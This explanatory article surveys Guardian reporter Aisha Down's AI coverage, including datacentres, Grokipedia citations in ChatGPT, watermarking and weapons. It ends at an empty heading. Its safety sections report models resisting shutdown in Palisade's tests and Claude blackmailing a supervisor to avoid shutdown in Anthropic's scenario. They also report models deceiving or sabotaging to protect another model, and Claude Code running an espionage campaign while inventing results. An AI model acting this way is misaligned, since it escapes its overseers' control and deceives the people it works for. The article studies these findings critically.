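# Aisha Down's Guardian reporting on AI companies, AI safety and chatbot harms

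## Who Aisha Down is and what she covers

Aisha Down is a technology reporter at the Guardian, a British daily newspaper. She covers artificial intelligence (AI) companies, the safety of their products, the harm chatbots can do to their users and, through much of 2026, the industry's datacentres and power supplies. In the notes to its April 2026 podcast episode *Mythos*, the paper described her as a reporter covering AI. By late August, it was calling her its "global technology reporter", in the notes to *Everyone hates datacentres. Do we really need them?* (2026). Neither description includes her start date or earlier career. Her earliest known AI article dates from October 2025, though she may well have written for the paper before then.

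### The technology she writes about

Most of her AI stories concern language models, which are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Given the words "the weather today is", a model calculates the probability of every word or piece of a word that could come next, such as perhaps 40% for "fine", 30% for "cold" and very little for "purple". It then draws one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, the developers' software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its probabilities match real text better, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so companies and outside researchers have to test a model to find out what it will do.

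A chatbot is a product that lets people talk with a language model. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many chatbots can search the web before they answer, and the answer is then only as good as the pages the search finds.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools. The model writes a command, such as "open this file", ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new text, which it uses to produce the next command. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times with nobody watching each step. Its mistakes can go beyond a chatbot's bad answers to include deleted files or break-ins. Agents are central to Down's stories on models that resist shutdown and on a cyber-espionage campaign.

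All of this runs in datacentres, which are buildings or groups of buildings full of computers, with the electricity supply and cooling that keep them going. Land and Climate Review's podcast episode on their emissions, *Is Big Tech telling the truth about AI's climate impact?*, describes them as "computer factories". Developers usually state a datacentre's size as the electrical power it can draw. The British government wants a scale of 500 megawatts for its AI growth zones (areas it has picked for large AI datacentres), which is enough power for well over a million average British homes.

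### Her AI articles by date

No complete public list of her work exists. The fullest partial list is *Aisha Down*, a profile page on journalist.net that lists articles from June to August 2026. Its summaries are unsigned and second-hand, and it dates articles only by month and leaves out co-authors. It also omits both of the articles on weapons that she co-wrote in June. Coverage of the months before June is thinner still, and the list stops at August because the profile does.

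- October 2025: AI models that resist shutdown in tests.
- November 2025: Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude.
- January 2026: ChatGPT's use of Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, as a source.
- March 2026: Britain's "phantom investments" in AI.
- 3 June 2026: *Can autonomous AI-powered killer drones take morality onboard?*, with Dan Milmo.
- 3 June 2026: *Future AI weapons such as drones should have moral code*, with Dan Milmo.
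- June 2026: *Slough is like an experiment*, on summer heat in a town full of datacentres.
- July 2026: *OpenAI's apparent failure to visit key site raises questions over UK investment*, on the Stargate UK project.
- July 2026: *What are Britain's AI growth zones*, an explainer.
- July 2026: *Landmark Scottish AI Project Has No Prospect of Meeting Renewables Promise*, on a site in Lanarkshire.
- July 2026: *It's smoke and mirrors*, on people who live near the Lanarkshire site.
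- July 2026: *Scotland could freeze datacentre projects*, on a motion by the Scottish National party.
- July 2026: *Stymied datacentre projects threaten global AI revolution*, on delays and cancellations worldwide.
- July 2026: *Datacentres drive up big tech's carbon emissions*, on Microsoft, Amazon and Google.
- August 2026: *Stock market turmoil sheds stark light on the opaque AI economy*, on a sell-off after Chinese advances in chipmaking.
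- August 2026: *Google DeepMind enters a new era*, on a change of leadership.
- August 2026: *Police Scotland warns 'robust security' needed*, on opposition to a datacentre in Larbert.
- August 2026: *Are Microsoft's AI plans being held back by a shortage of chips?*, on the company's claims about capacity.
- August 2026: *Claude to start watermarking AI-generated text*, on a hidden signal in Claude's writing.

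Down covers AI and other subjects. journalist.net's *Aisha Down* credits her with 23 items for those three months, of which 13 are about AI, including 10 about datacentres. The ten items on other subjects range from a trial of Meta over the design of Facebook and Instagram to Elon Musk's posts about British politics. Several are about US government money going to conservative groups in Europe.

### News and opinion

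Down writes news, which newspapers keep apart from comment. C. P. Scott, who edited the Guardian for 57 years, wrote that "comment is free, but facts are sacred", a line the paper still likes to repeat. A columnist argues for their own view, while a news reporter sets out what happened and what the people involved say about it, and attributes each opinion to whoever holds it. So when an academic in one of her articles calls a government plan unrealistic, that is the academic's judgement, and readers can't infer Down's personal position on AI from the people she quotes.

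Down and her editors still shape the coverage through their choices. They decide that a datacentre in Scotland deserves several articles in two months, whom to call about it and which quotation comes first. Ten datacentre stories in three months emphasise electricity, land and money, and a reader who relied on them alone would learn little about what AI models can do. Headlines are weaker evidence of a reporter's own framing, because editors usually write them.

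In an investigation, the newspaper makes the central claim itself rather than attributing it to a source. In the Microsoft story, for example, the Guardian compared the company's public statements about capacity with internal figures for installed chips and found an apparent gap. The newspaper is responsible for that comparison, which Microsoft disputes. Readers can assess such a story by checking the documents and arithmetic, and a quoted opinion by considering who the speaker is and what they are in a position to know.

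She speaks in her own voice on the Guardian's podcasts. On 30 March 2026 she was the guest on *UK's big, risky AI bet*, a 23-minute episode about the phantom investments and the risk the government has taken if the technology "all goes bust". On 21 April she talked to the science journalist Ian Sample about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that the company limited access to it. They discussed what that decision revealed about Anthropic's strategy and whether the model might lead to more regulation. On 27 August she discussed the backlash against datacentres with the presenter Madeleine Finlay. She has more room for interpretation in these conversations than in news stories, so the recordings are the best place to look for her own judgements. The published episode notes give only the topics. All three conversations are with colleagues about her stories, and no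 interview with an outside publication about her career or her own views on AI has come to light.

### Weapons, DeepMind and watermarks

Three of her subjects from the summer of 2026 stand apart from the datacentre work, and in each the attribution matters.

Down and her Guardian colleague Dan Milmo wrote the two articles of 3 June about weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. According to a second-hand account by the computer scientist Alan Dix in *Autonomous AI warfare* (2026), their main news is that David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, has changed his view of such weapons. He used to hold that they could not comply with international humanitarian law, but now believes that engineers can program them with a "moral code". The law obliges an attacker to tell fighters from civilians and to call off a strike if the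 expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. The dispute is over whether anyone can program that second judgement in advance, for situations nobody has foreseen, and who is responsible when the program gets it wrong.

Omand changed his mind days after the Financial Times reported on British military interest in lethal strikes without human approval. Dix quotes the armed forces minister, Al Carns, as saying that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". Dix calls this self-contradictory and treats Omand's new position as part of a softening in Britain's stance. Dix, who opposes these weapons, infers the softening from the remarks of two men, one of them long out of office. Milmo and Down are not arguing for moral drones in the articles.

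The DeepMind article is about Google's main AI laboratory, which is based in London and develops the Gemini models. Its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, gave up day-to-day leadership to become its chair, while serving as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations. According to the summary in journalist.net's *Aisha Down*, former executives saw the change as a sign that DeepMind had lost its independence and that Google was bringing it under closer control from the United States. The article also described worries in August about Gemini's competitiveness and the departure of leading researchers, as well as fears among employees and campaigners that work for the Pentagon would weaken the laboratory's ethical commitments. Google denied that the change had anything to do with Gemini's performance and said it would free Hassabis for scientific work.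 The new job titles are fact, but the loss of independence is an interpretation by people who know the laboratory well but no longer work there, and Google has the most reason to deny a problem.

The watermarking article covers Anthropic's plan to put a hidden statistical signal into text that Claude produces, in response to an EU requirement due to take effect in December 2026. A language model normally chooses each word using a random draw. A watermarking model instead bases the draw on a sequence generated from a secret key. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can test whether the words match the sequence more often than they would by chance.

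John Gruber, who writes a technology blog, argued that watermarking could constrain Claude and make its writing less precise. Steven Murdoch, a professor at University College London, replied that readers should notice no effect, because the model stays statistically unpredictable. Who is right depends on the watermark's design. Some watermarks change only the source of randomness used to pick each word. If "fine" had a 40% chance of being picked and "cold" had 30%, they keep those chances, so quality cannot fall across many texts. Other watermarks raise the odds of a secret set of words, so the model occasionally produces a slightly worse word than it otherwise would. Murdoch's reply fits the first type, and if Anthropic's watermark is of that type, Gruber's worry has little basis.

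Such a signal can help teachers and editors identify AI-written work. It can also help developers keep machine-made text out of their training data, which reduces the risk of "model collapse", the decline in quality when models learn from the output of earlier models. But a short reply contains too few draws for a reliable test, and a passage with only one natural wording contains almost none. A thorough rewrite by a person or another model can also remove the pattern.

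## Two safety stories: models that resist shutdown and the Claude espionage case

Down's AI stories of October and November 2025 each report another organisation's finding, unlike the Guardian's own tests of ChatGPT two months later. The first is about Palisade Research, a US group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The second is about Anthropic, which had caught hackers using its product. Outsiders have since repeated part of Palisade's work, but they can check very little of Anthropic's.

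### Palisade's shutdown tests

In October, Down reported Palisade's suggestion that AI models may be developing a "survival drive", meaning they act to keep themselves running. According to the second-hand account in TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025), most of the models complied with an order to shut down, but Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 resisted even after Palisade clarified it. The more neutral term "shutdown resistance" covers any test where a model interferes with an attempt to switch it off, whatever the cause.

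*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the experiment from a sceptical philosopher's point of view. Palisade gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by typing a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next time the model typed the command, it would start a script that switched the model off. If the model still answered later problems, Palisade counted the run as resistance. Palisade ran each version of the test 1,000 times, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

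The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Palisade then told the models, in steadily stronger terms, to accept a shutdown. A plain instruction cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade specified that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. The strongest wording gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", and Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

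One result in Palisade's October update seems to contradict this. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes almost the same strong wording, yet reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. It also names Gemini 2.5 among the models that resisted in the original study. The Grok 4 figures may come from different versions of the test. An instruction can be in the user's message or in the system prompt, which is text a developer places before a conversation. Thorstad's figures are for the user's message, and BlueDot Impact notes that Palisade saw more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt. That is odd, since developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. Live Science doesn't say where the instruction was placed, so this explanation is a guess.

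### Survival, ambiguity or training

Palisade offered survival as one of several possible explanations. In the update that Live Science quotes, the researchers wrote that survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions "can't be the whole explanation". They thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer's software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more common. If the score depends only on finishing, a model that obeys an interruption gets no score. Over many tasks, the model may learn to put finishing ahead of following instructions. Palisade said it still needed to test this idea.

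Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions. The original test told a model to finish the problems and to let the shutdown happen, but didn't make clear enough which order took priority. Thorstad reports that when the DeepMind team told three leading models that the shutdown took priority and spelled out what complying would involve, the resistance fell to zero. It stayed there when the team added that the shutdown would wipe the model and allow a more capable one to replace it. In another version, the shutdown order arrived only after the model had finished its maths, and all three models complied every time.

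Those last two results are strong evidence against a survival drive. A model acting to preserve itself should have resisted more when threatened with deletion, and finishing the maths should have made no difference.

One Palisade finding looks like evidence of self-preservation. TRT World reports that models resisted more when Palisade told them "you will never run again". But this also fits the training explanation, because a model that never runs again can't resume its task. The two teams' results are compatible if the permanence of a shutdown matters only when the order of priorities is unclear. The results are also consistent with a weak preference for staying on, which clear instructions override.

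It is also hard to attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions. An instruction that takes priority over literally any other is hard to misread, yet in the October update Grok 4 resisted it almost every time. DeepMind's wording may have been clearer still, but a person would not have needed it. Training that rewards finishing tasks explains both the resistance and why it shrinks as the instructions improve. This explanation is the hardest for outsiders to test, because the companies keep the details of their training private.

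### Adler's argument

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, gave the Guardian a broader reason to expect such behaviour. TRT World quotes him as saying that surviving is "an important instrumental step for many different goals a model could pursue". A program that has to finish a set of problems, run a business or win a game will usually do better if it keeps running, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a built-in wish to live.

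This argument makes the training explanation less reassuring. A model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is a small example of what Adler describes, and it could resist for the same reason in every new task. How much this matters depends on where the model's goals come from. If a model only takes on the goal in its instructions, a developer can add that shutdown comes first, and the DeepMind result suggests that current models will comply. A goal fixed by training would be harder to override with a prompt. Palisade's maths test can't distinguish well between the two cases, because the researchers studied only a goal they had put in the prompt.

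Thorstad objects to the argument itself. Survival may help with one of a system's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want, so showing that a model will probably resist shutdown requires knowing its goals and how it weighs them. The objection is stronger in the cases that worry people most, where letting the system continue would cause a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would also wreck many of the goals that survival is supposed to serve. This is a fair objection to treating resistance as inevitable, but it is less effective against Adler's weaker claim that survival is useful for many goals.

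Thorstad also argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models, but that is true only of the reworded tests. With the original instructions, o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown about as often as Grok 4.

Other critics objected that the tests were artificial. No company deploys a model to do simple sums under a threat of shutdown, and a model may treat such a strange situation as a puzzle. Down's article included two replies, which The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* quotes. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, said people could "nitpick" the set-up for ever, but that models were clearly getting better at achieving things in ways their developers did not intend. Thirteen models on one task are weak evidence for a trend, though the most capable did resist most. Adler's reply was more modest and more convincing.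 He said companies don't want this behaviour "even in contrived scenarios", and that the results show where safety techniques fall short. An artificial test can expose a failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't show how often that failure would happen in ordinary use.

"Survival drive" is therefore a poor name for what Palisade measured. The experiments show that some models prioritized a task over an order to stop, sometimes even when the order was very explicit, but they give little evidence that the models were trying to survive.

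### Later tests without a competing task

Other experiments are harder to explain as a model trying to finish its task. Thorstad describes one that Anthropic published earlier in 2025, in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails. From the emails, Claude could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5pm. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models Anthropic tested also resorted to blackmail when they were given no particular goal. Anthropic's researchers could not tell how much a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up each contributed.

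In April 2026 researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses published a study of models that protect other models. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, orders Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI. The April version covered seven models, and the conference paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, covers eight, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight used deception or sabotage to protect the other model in at least some cases. They did so more often for a model that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99%.

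In this study, the user's task was to shut down another model. Training that rewards finishing tasks should have led the model to obey, so it cannot fully explain the disobedience. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers' suggested explanations include imitation of the protective behaviour common in human writing, a general aversion to harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity". None of these is a survival drive in the ordinary sense, because the model that disobeys is not the one facing shutdown. But the study also found stronger self-preservation when another model was present, which Palisade's explanation does not cover.

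The experimenters never asked any model to protect another, but they did tell each one about its past dealings with the other model. A language model trained on novels and films could easily continue that setup as a story about loyalty. A developer would still have to deal with the disobedience, whatever its cause.

### Anthropic's espionage report

In November, Down reported Anthropic's statement that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, an AI agent the company sells for programming, to attack about 30 organisations. The primary source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a public statement with a longer report attached. The company noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying those affected. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions,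 chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The hackers succeeded in only "a small number of cases", or a "handful" in Anthropic's full report. Some of the coverage overstated the number of breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise one of the more careful articles, opened with the claim that the group had breached "at least 30" organisations.

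Anthropic says Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work but doesn't define how it counted. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting to attack or to decide what data to take. The full report works through two examples. In one, Claude ran for one to four hours and people spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude ran for two to six hours and people spent five to twenty minutes. If the short times go together and the long times go together, people contributed 3 to 5% of the time, well below the 10 to 20% of effort that Anthropic attributes to them overall. Anthropic must have counted something other than time, or included other work.

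The figure also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that the same operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. He also said the operation was not fully automatic, which is more cautious than the statement's "without substantial human intervention".

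According to the full report, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the hackers had to check its results. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that these errors may explain the low success rate. Anthropic also overstated the attack's speed, first writing that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

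### The missing indicators

Security researchers complained most about what Anthropic had left out. Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which other organisations can use to check whether the same group has hit them. Murray points out that Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that there was "nothing in the report" defenders could act on, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and detectable with existing products. The Stack quotes a consultant's verdict of "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it.

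Anthropic's own report describes the tools as mostly open source, so Beaumont's point about familiar techniques does not refute it. The company claimed the attack was new because an AI agent had operated those tools with little supervision. The more telling point came from Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, who credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done just as well.

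According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card, another security expert, called the report a "marketing stunt". Anthropic has a commercial interest, and its statement also recommends AI for cyber defence. But a company inventing an advertisement would be unlikely to choose a story in which criminals misuse its product and the product makes up results. Anthropic's motive is only a reason to want more evidence.

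The attribution to China also rests on Anthropic's word. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and activity that kept to office hours and stopped at weekends and on a Chinese holiday. Working hours are easy to fake, but Klein said he had other evidence he could not disclose. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, condemned "accusations made without evidence", according to *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times report published in The Star. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model, and wondered whether they had wanted Washington to notice.

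### What has happened since

The US Congress took the report seriously but added no independent evidence. On 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) cited Anthropic's findings and described the operation as "partially autonomous", a fairer label than some of Anthropic's. Logan Graham of Anthropic appeared before two subcommittees on 17 December, according to the transcript in the committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Members' questions about AI started from the report, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. No victim, government or other security company is known to have publicly confirmed the 2025 campaign from its own evidence.

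Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the method the company described in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigates, from state services to lone individuals. In one criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data from more than 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours. Another case involves a group whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. If that is right, what puzzled Saade is less surprising, since other state hackers have also been willing to use Claude.

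These cases make the 2025 account more plausible, though the same company reported them. Anthropic now calls the earlier campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, whereas in 2025 it had "high confidence", but one word in a summary may not mean the company has changed its mind. The newer report includes indicators of compromise for several cases, which addresses part of the critics' complaint. For the Russian case, it also cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of attack through hotel wifi, so readers can compare the two companies' accounts.

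### How far outsiders could check

Palisade published its code, so outsiders could repeat the test. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week BlueDot Impact project ran it 100 times on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and found resistance in about 15% of runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had reported. The gap is near the edge of what chance would produce with so few runs, but the behaviour clearly reappeared. The participant then switched to DeepMind's style of wording and saw no resistance in another 100 runs, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%. These runs checked both sides' main observations on that model, but nobody could check Palisade's preferred explanation in the same way, because that would take access to the companies' training.

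Nobody can rerun the espionage campaign. Published indicators would have let other organisations search their own systems and perhaps confirm that the attack happened. Organisations that received the indicators privately may have done so. But even a full set would not have shown how much of the work Claude did. The 80 to 90% figure comes from Anthropic's records of Claude's use, and the company acknowledges that it could not see what the hackers did outside Claude. An independent investigator would need those records to test the figure, and would need the evidence Klein withheld to test the link to China.

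## Chatbot harms: the Grokipedia test and stories about users

In January 2026, Down reported on a test in which the Guardian asked ChatGPT more than a dozen questions. The answers cited Grokipedia nine times. Grokipedia is the online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Elon Musk considers too liberal. Grok writes the articles, and readers can only suggest changes. The worry behind the story is that mistakes or political slant in these articles could reach people who use another company's chatbot and have never heard of Grokipedia.

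### How a chatbot finds and cites a source

A language model can answer from its training without looking anything up. ChatGPT searches the web when the user asks it to. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says it also searches automatically when a question may benefit from recent information.

The model rewrites the question as one or more search queries. ChatGPT sometimes sends these to outside search companies, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. The model gets back a list of results and can then open a page or look for particular words within it. The text it finds becomes part of its input, and it writes the answer from the question, that text and its training. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the answer carries a separate record for each citation, with the page's address, the page's title and the citation's position in the answer.

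Material from a Grokipedia article therefore appears in an answer if the search returns the article and the model uses it. Neither step establishes that the article is right. The model can also cite a page for a claim the page doesn't support. OpenAI warns that citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises users to open them.

### Which questions drew the citations

The Guardian tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the month before as its "most advanced frontier model for professional work", according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. All accounts of the test used here are second-hand. Several questions were about Iran, including the salaries of the Basij, a paramilitary force, and the ownership of the Mostazafan Foundation, which has ties to the state (Muntinga, 2026, *Guardian research*). ChatGPT cited Grokipedia for the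 claim that the mobile operator MTN-Irancell has links to the office of Iran's supreme leader. 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source* quotes Down's article as saying that this claim went further than Wikipedia.

ChatGPT also cited Grokipedia on Sir Richard Evans, a British historian who was an expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving in a libel trial. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that the answers repeated discredited claims about him. This is the most serious result in the test because the repeated claims are documented as false. The MTN-Irancell answer is weaker evidence, since a claim can go further than Wikipedia does and still be true.

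The Guardian found Grokipedia citations in Claude's answers too, on subjects from petroleum production to Scottish ales.

ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian asked it to repeat misinformation about the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, media bias against Donald Trump or the HIV/Aids epidemic. Reporters had already found falsehoods in Grokipedia on all three.

Obscure subjects may be more exposed because fewer good pages cover them. A search about HIV returns pages from health agencies, hospitals and newspapers, but a search in English for the owners of an Iranian foundation returns far fewer, so a long encyclopedia article on that subject is likely to rank well. Researchers call such a gap a "data void". Chatbots may also use lower-ranked search results than people do. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written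 summaries above its search results, were less likely than ordinary Google search to draw on popular websites or on government and educational ones.

But the wording of the questions may also have mattered. On the famous subjects, the Guardian asked ChatGPT directly to repeat misinformation, which could itself prompt a refusal or a search for fact-checks. If the questions about Iran and Evans were ordinary requests for information, the Guardian changed both the subject and the wording, so the test cannot separate their effects.

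### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told the Guardian that ChatGPT's search "aims to draw from a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints". The company said it applied safety filters to reduce the risk of showing links associated with "high-severity harms" and had programmes to filter out low-credibility information and influence campaigns. It also said ChatGPT clearly showed its sources.

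A filter for severe harm would probably not catch a wrong salary or a false line in a historian's biography. Visible citations made the Guardian's test possible, but they help only readers who open them and know what Grokipedia is. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes experts who feared that readers would instead take a citation as a sign that someone had vetted the source. OpenAI's reply leaves open the most relevant point, whether the company counts Grokipedia as low-credibility.

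Down's article also raised "LLM grooming", which means publishing large amounts of material online so that language models will pick it up and repeat it. The test gives no evidence that Grokipedia was intended for this, and chatbots would cite it in the same way even if it wasn't.

### What nine citations can show

The count of nine is not enough to work out an error rate. Suppose the Guardian asked 13 questions, the smallest number that fits "more than a dozen". If nine answers cited Grokipedia once each, 69% of the answers used it. If three answers cited it three times each, 23% did. Even if the questions were a random sample, with only 13 of them the plausible range would be about 42% to 87% in the first case and 8% to 50% in the second. Reporters looking for a problem also have good reason not to choose questions at random.

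Citing Grokipedia does not make an answer false. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found much of Grokipedia "highly derivative of Wikipedia", so an answer that cites it may contain the same facts as Wikipedia. An answer that doesn't cite Grokipedia can also be wrong.

The test's handful of examples is enough to establish that GPT-5.2 used Grokipedia as a source on several unrelated subjects and that OpenAI's filters did not prevent this. The Evans answers show that false claims could also get through the filters.

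### How often chatbots cite Grokipedia

Companies that sell advice on search rankings have published much larger counts. One of them, Ahrefs, found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts (about 2%) and Wikipedia in about 2.9 million, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns*. Ahrefs found only two Perplexity answers that cited Grokipedia.

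Another company, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia made up 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Ahrefs' figure is higher partly because it counted answers, while Profound counted citations, and one answer can have many. At 15 citations per answer, Ahrefs' figure would still come to about 0.13% of citations, roughly ten times Profound's estimate. The companies probably used different prompts, so neither figure is a reliable rate for ordinary users. Still, both suggest that the Guardian's questions were far more likely than typical ones to bring up Grokipedia.

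*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reports that by March, Ahrefs had counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across several AI products, compared with 24.9 million of Wikipedia. Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations as Grokipedia but 1,615 times as many visits from search engines. Chatbots were thus citing Grokipedia much more than one would expect from its small human readership.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) quotes Malte Landwehr of the analytics company Peec AI, who saw ChatGPT and two Google AI products recommend Grokipedia less often from late January or early February. The decline began within days of Down's article, but Grokipedia also lost ground in Google's ordinary results at that time. A fall across two companies' products fits a change in search rankings better than a response by OpenAI to the Guardian, though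 nobody has shown the cause. The decline continued in April, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026), and an August update to that article reported further drops.

Such figures can go out of date within weeks. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% in August, according to the tracking company Promptwatch. The company cautioned that a fault in its data collection could explain some of the drop.

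Grokipedia is a small part of a wider pattern of chatbots citing AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through a program that detects AI writing, which flagged about 16% of them, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true figures may be higher, because the program missed nearly a third of the articles in a sample from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Most of the flagged pages came from sites the chatbots rarely cited, and the 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of them. These findings support the idea that chatbots pick up AI-written text from little-known sources, but also show that the problem extends to mainstream subjects. The study did not measure whether the flagged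 pages were accurate.

### Measuring the errors

A test of accuracy needs questions whose answers the testers already know. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines* describes one way to get them. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers and asked the chatbots to identify the source of an excerpt from each article, which made every reply easy to mark.

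For Grokipedia, researchers could write a fixed list of questions, half on obscure subjects and half on famous ones, all in the same neutral wording. They would ask each question many times, since a chatbot's answers vary, and would use the ordinary website, since answers through the developers' interface can differ. Someone who couldn't see the citations would check each claim against primary documents. To learn whether Grokipedia causes errors, the researchers would repeat the exercise with the site blocked from the search results, because a high error rate alone might only mean that obscure questions are hard.

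Asking 200 questions ten times each would take considerable work and produce 2,000 answers. If 2% cited Grokipedia, the researchers would have 40 relevant answers, and an error rate estimated from 40 answers can be off by as much as 15 percentage points either way. Repeated answers to the same question would make the estimate even less certain. To get a useful result, the researchers would need to concentrate on subjects where Grokipedia comes up often and disclose that choice.

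### What a Grokipedia citation can pass on

The damage also depends on how good the articles are. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined the two articles about him. He counted 32 errors in a 5,600-word biography, seven of them apparently invented. The other article merged his career with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors, though Adair thought Grokipedia was better at finding obscure details. One biography is weak evidence about millions of other articles, but few people could check it as well as its subject. Such errors harm the person described as well as the reader, as the Evans case also shows.

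For much of 2026, nobody could get such mistakes corrected. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decision on any suggestion after late April. More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add SpaceX's stock market listing to the company's article. A chatbot that cited a page that was no longer being updated could repeat an old error or leave out recent events. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

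Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a text-classifying program to compare 1,614 American politicians' biographies in Wikipedia and Grokipedia. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it, but this was true for only about half of Democrats. The shift depended more on a politician's ideology than on party. Grokipedia moved the most conservative politicians' biographies to the right and the most liberal ones' to the left, roughly doubling the spread found in Wikipedia. The program can't distinguish an author who takes a politician's side from one who describes the politician's views at length, so some of the difference may reflect content rather than bias.

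### Who wrote the Guardian's stories about harm to users

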